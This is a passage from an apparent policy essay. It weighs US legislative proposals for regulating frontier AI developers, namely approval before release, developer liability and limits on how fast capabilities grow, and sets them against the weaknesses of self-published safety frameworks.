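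The evaluators can't stop a training run, and they can do little if the company openly rewrites its promise, because then there is no breach to discover. Laws that make companies follow their own published frameworks, such as California's Senate Bill 53 and New York's RAISE Act, have the same weakness, because a company that finds its framework too demanding can publish a weaker one and follow that.

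### Approval before release and limits on speed

A regulator can close that gap by taking the decision away from the developer. In early December 2026, the publication Transformer described three major proposals in the US Congress, none of which had become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block models it found dangerous. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would do this without setting binding federal safety standards for developers. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

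Approval before release suits the release example because the model already exists and officials can test it. The developer can't choose the 110 over the 90 by itself, and the regulator hasn't paid for the training and doesn't lose the revenue. But approval comes too late to prevent harm from training or theft, and it doesn't restrict what a company does with a model internally. It would also give a developer a reason to keep its most dangerous models for its own researchers. An evaluator inside the company could notice this, so approval works better when combined with an internal evaluator.

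The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm other people. In the release example, if liability for such harm raises the developer's share of it from 40 to more than 60, delay becomes the developer's better choice even if there is no penalty for breaking the promise. This works only if courts can trace the harm to the model and the company can afford to pay, and a catastrophe might make both impossible.

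A limit on speed applies before anyone knows whether a particular model is dangerous, so nobody has to give up a finished model to obey it. Like Guillouet and Martimort's early cap, it restricts activity without waiting for evidence that a threshold has been crossed, and it has the same drawback of slowing harmless work along with dangerous work. Because the limit would also bind competitors, a company that obeyed it would fall less far behind than one that paused alone.

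The government would need a way to measure speed. Reasonable analyses of Anthropic's recent acceleration gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, so a company accused of exceeding a limit of twice the earlier pace could probably find a reasonable calculation that put it under the limit. Officials could instead limit the growth in training computation, which they can check in advance, but that limit would not cover improvements in methods.

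Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. Under the illustrative figures in Anthropic's policy, effective compute would grow 27-fold in that time at the normal pace and 729-fold at double the pace.
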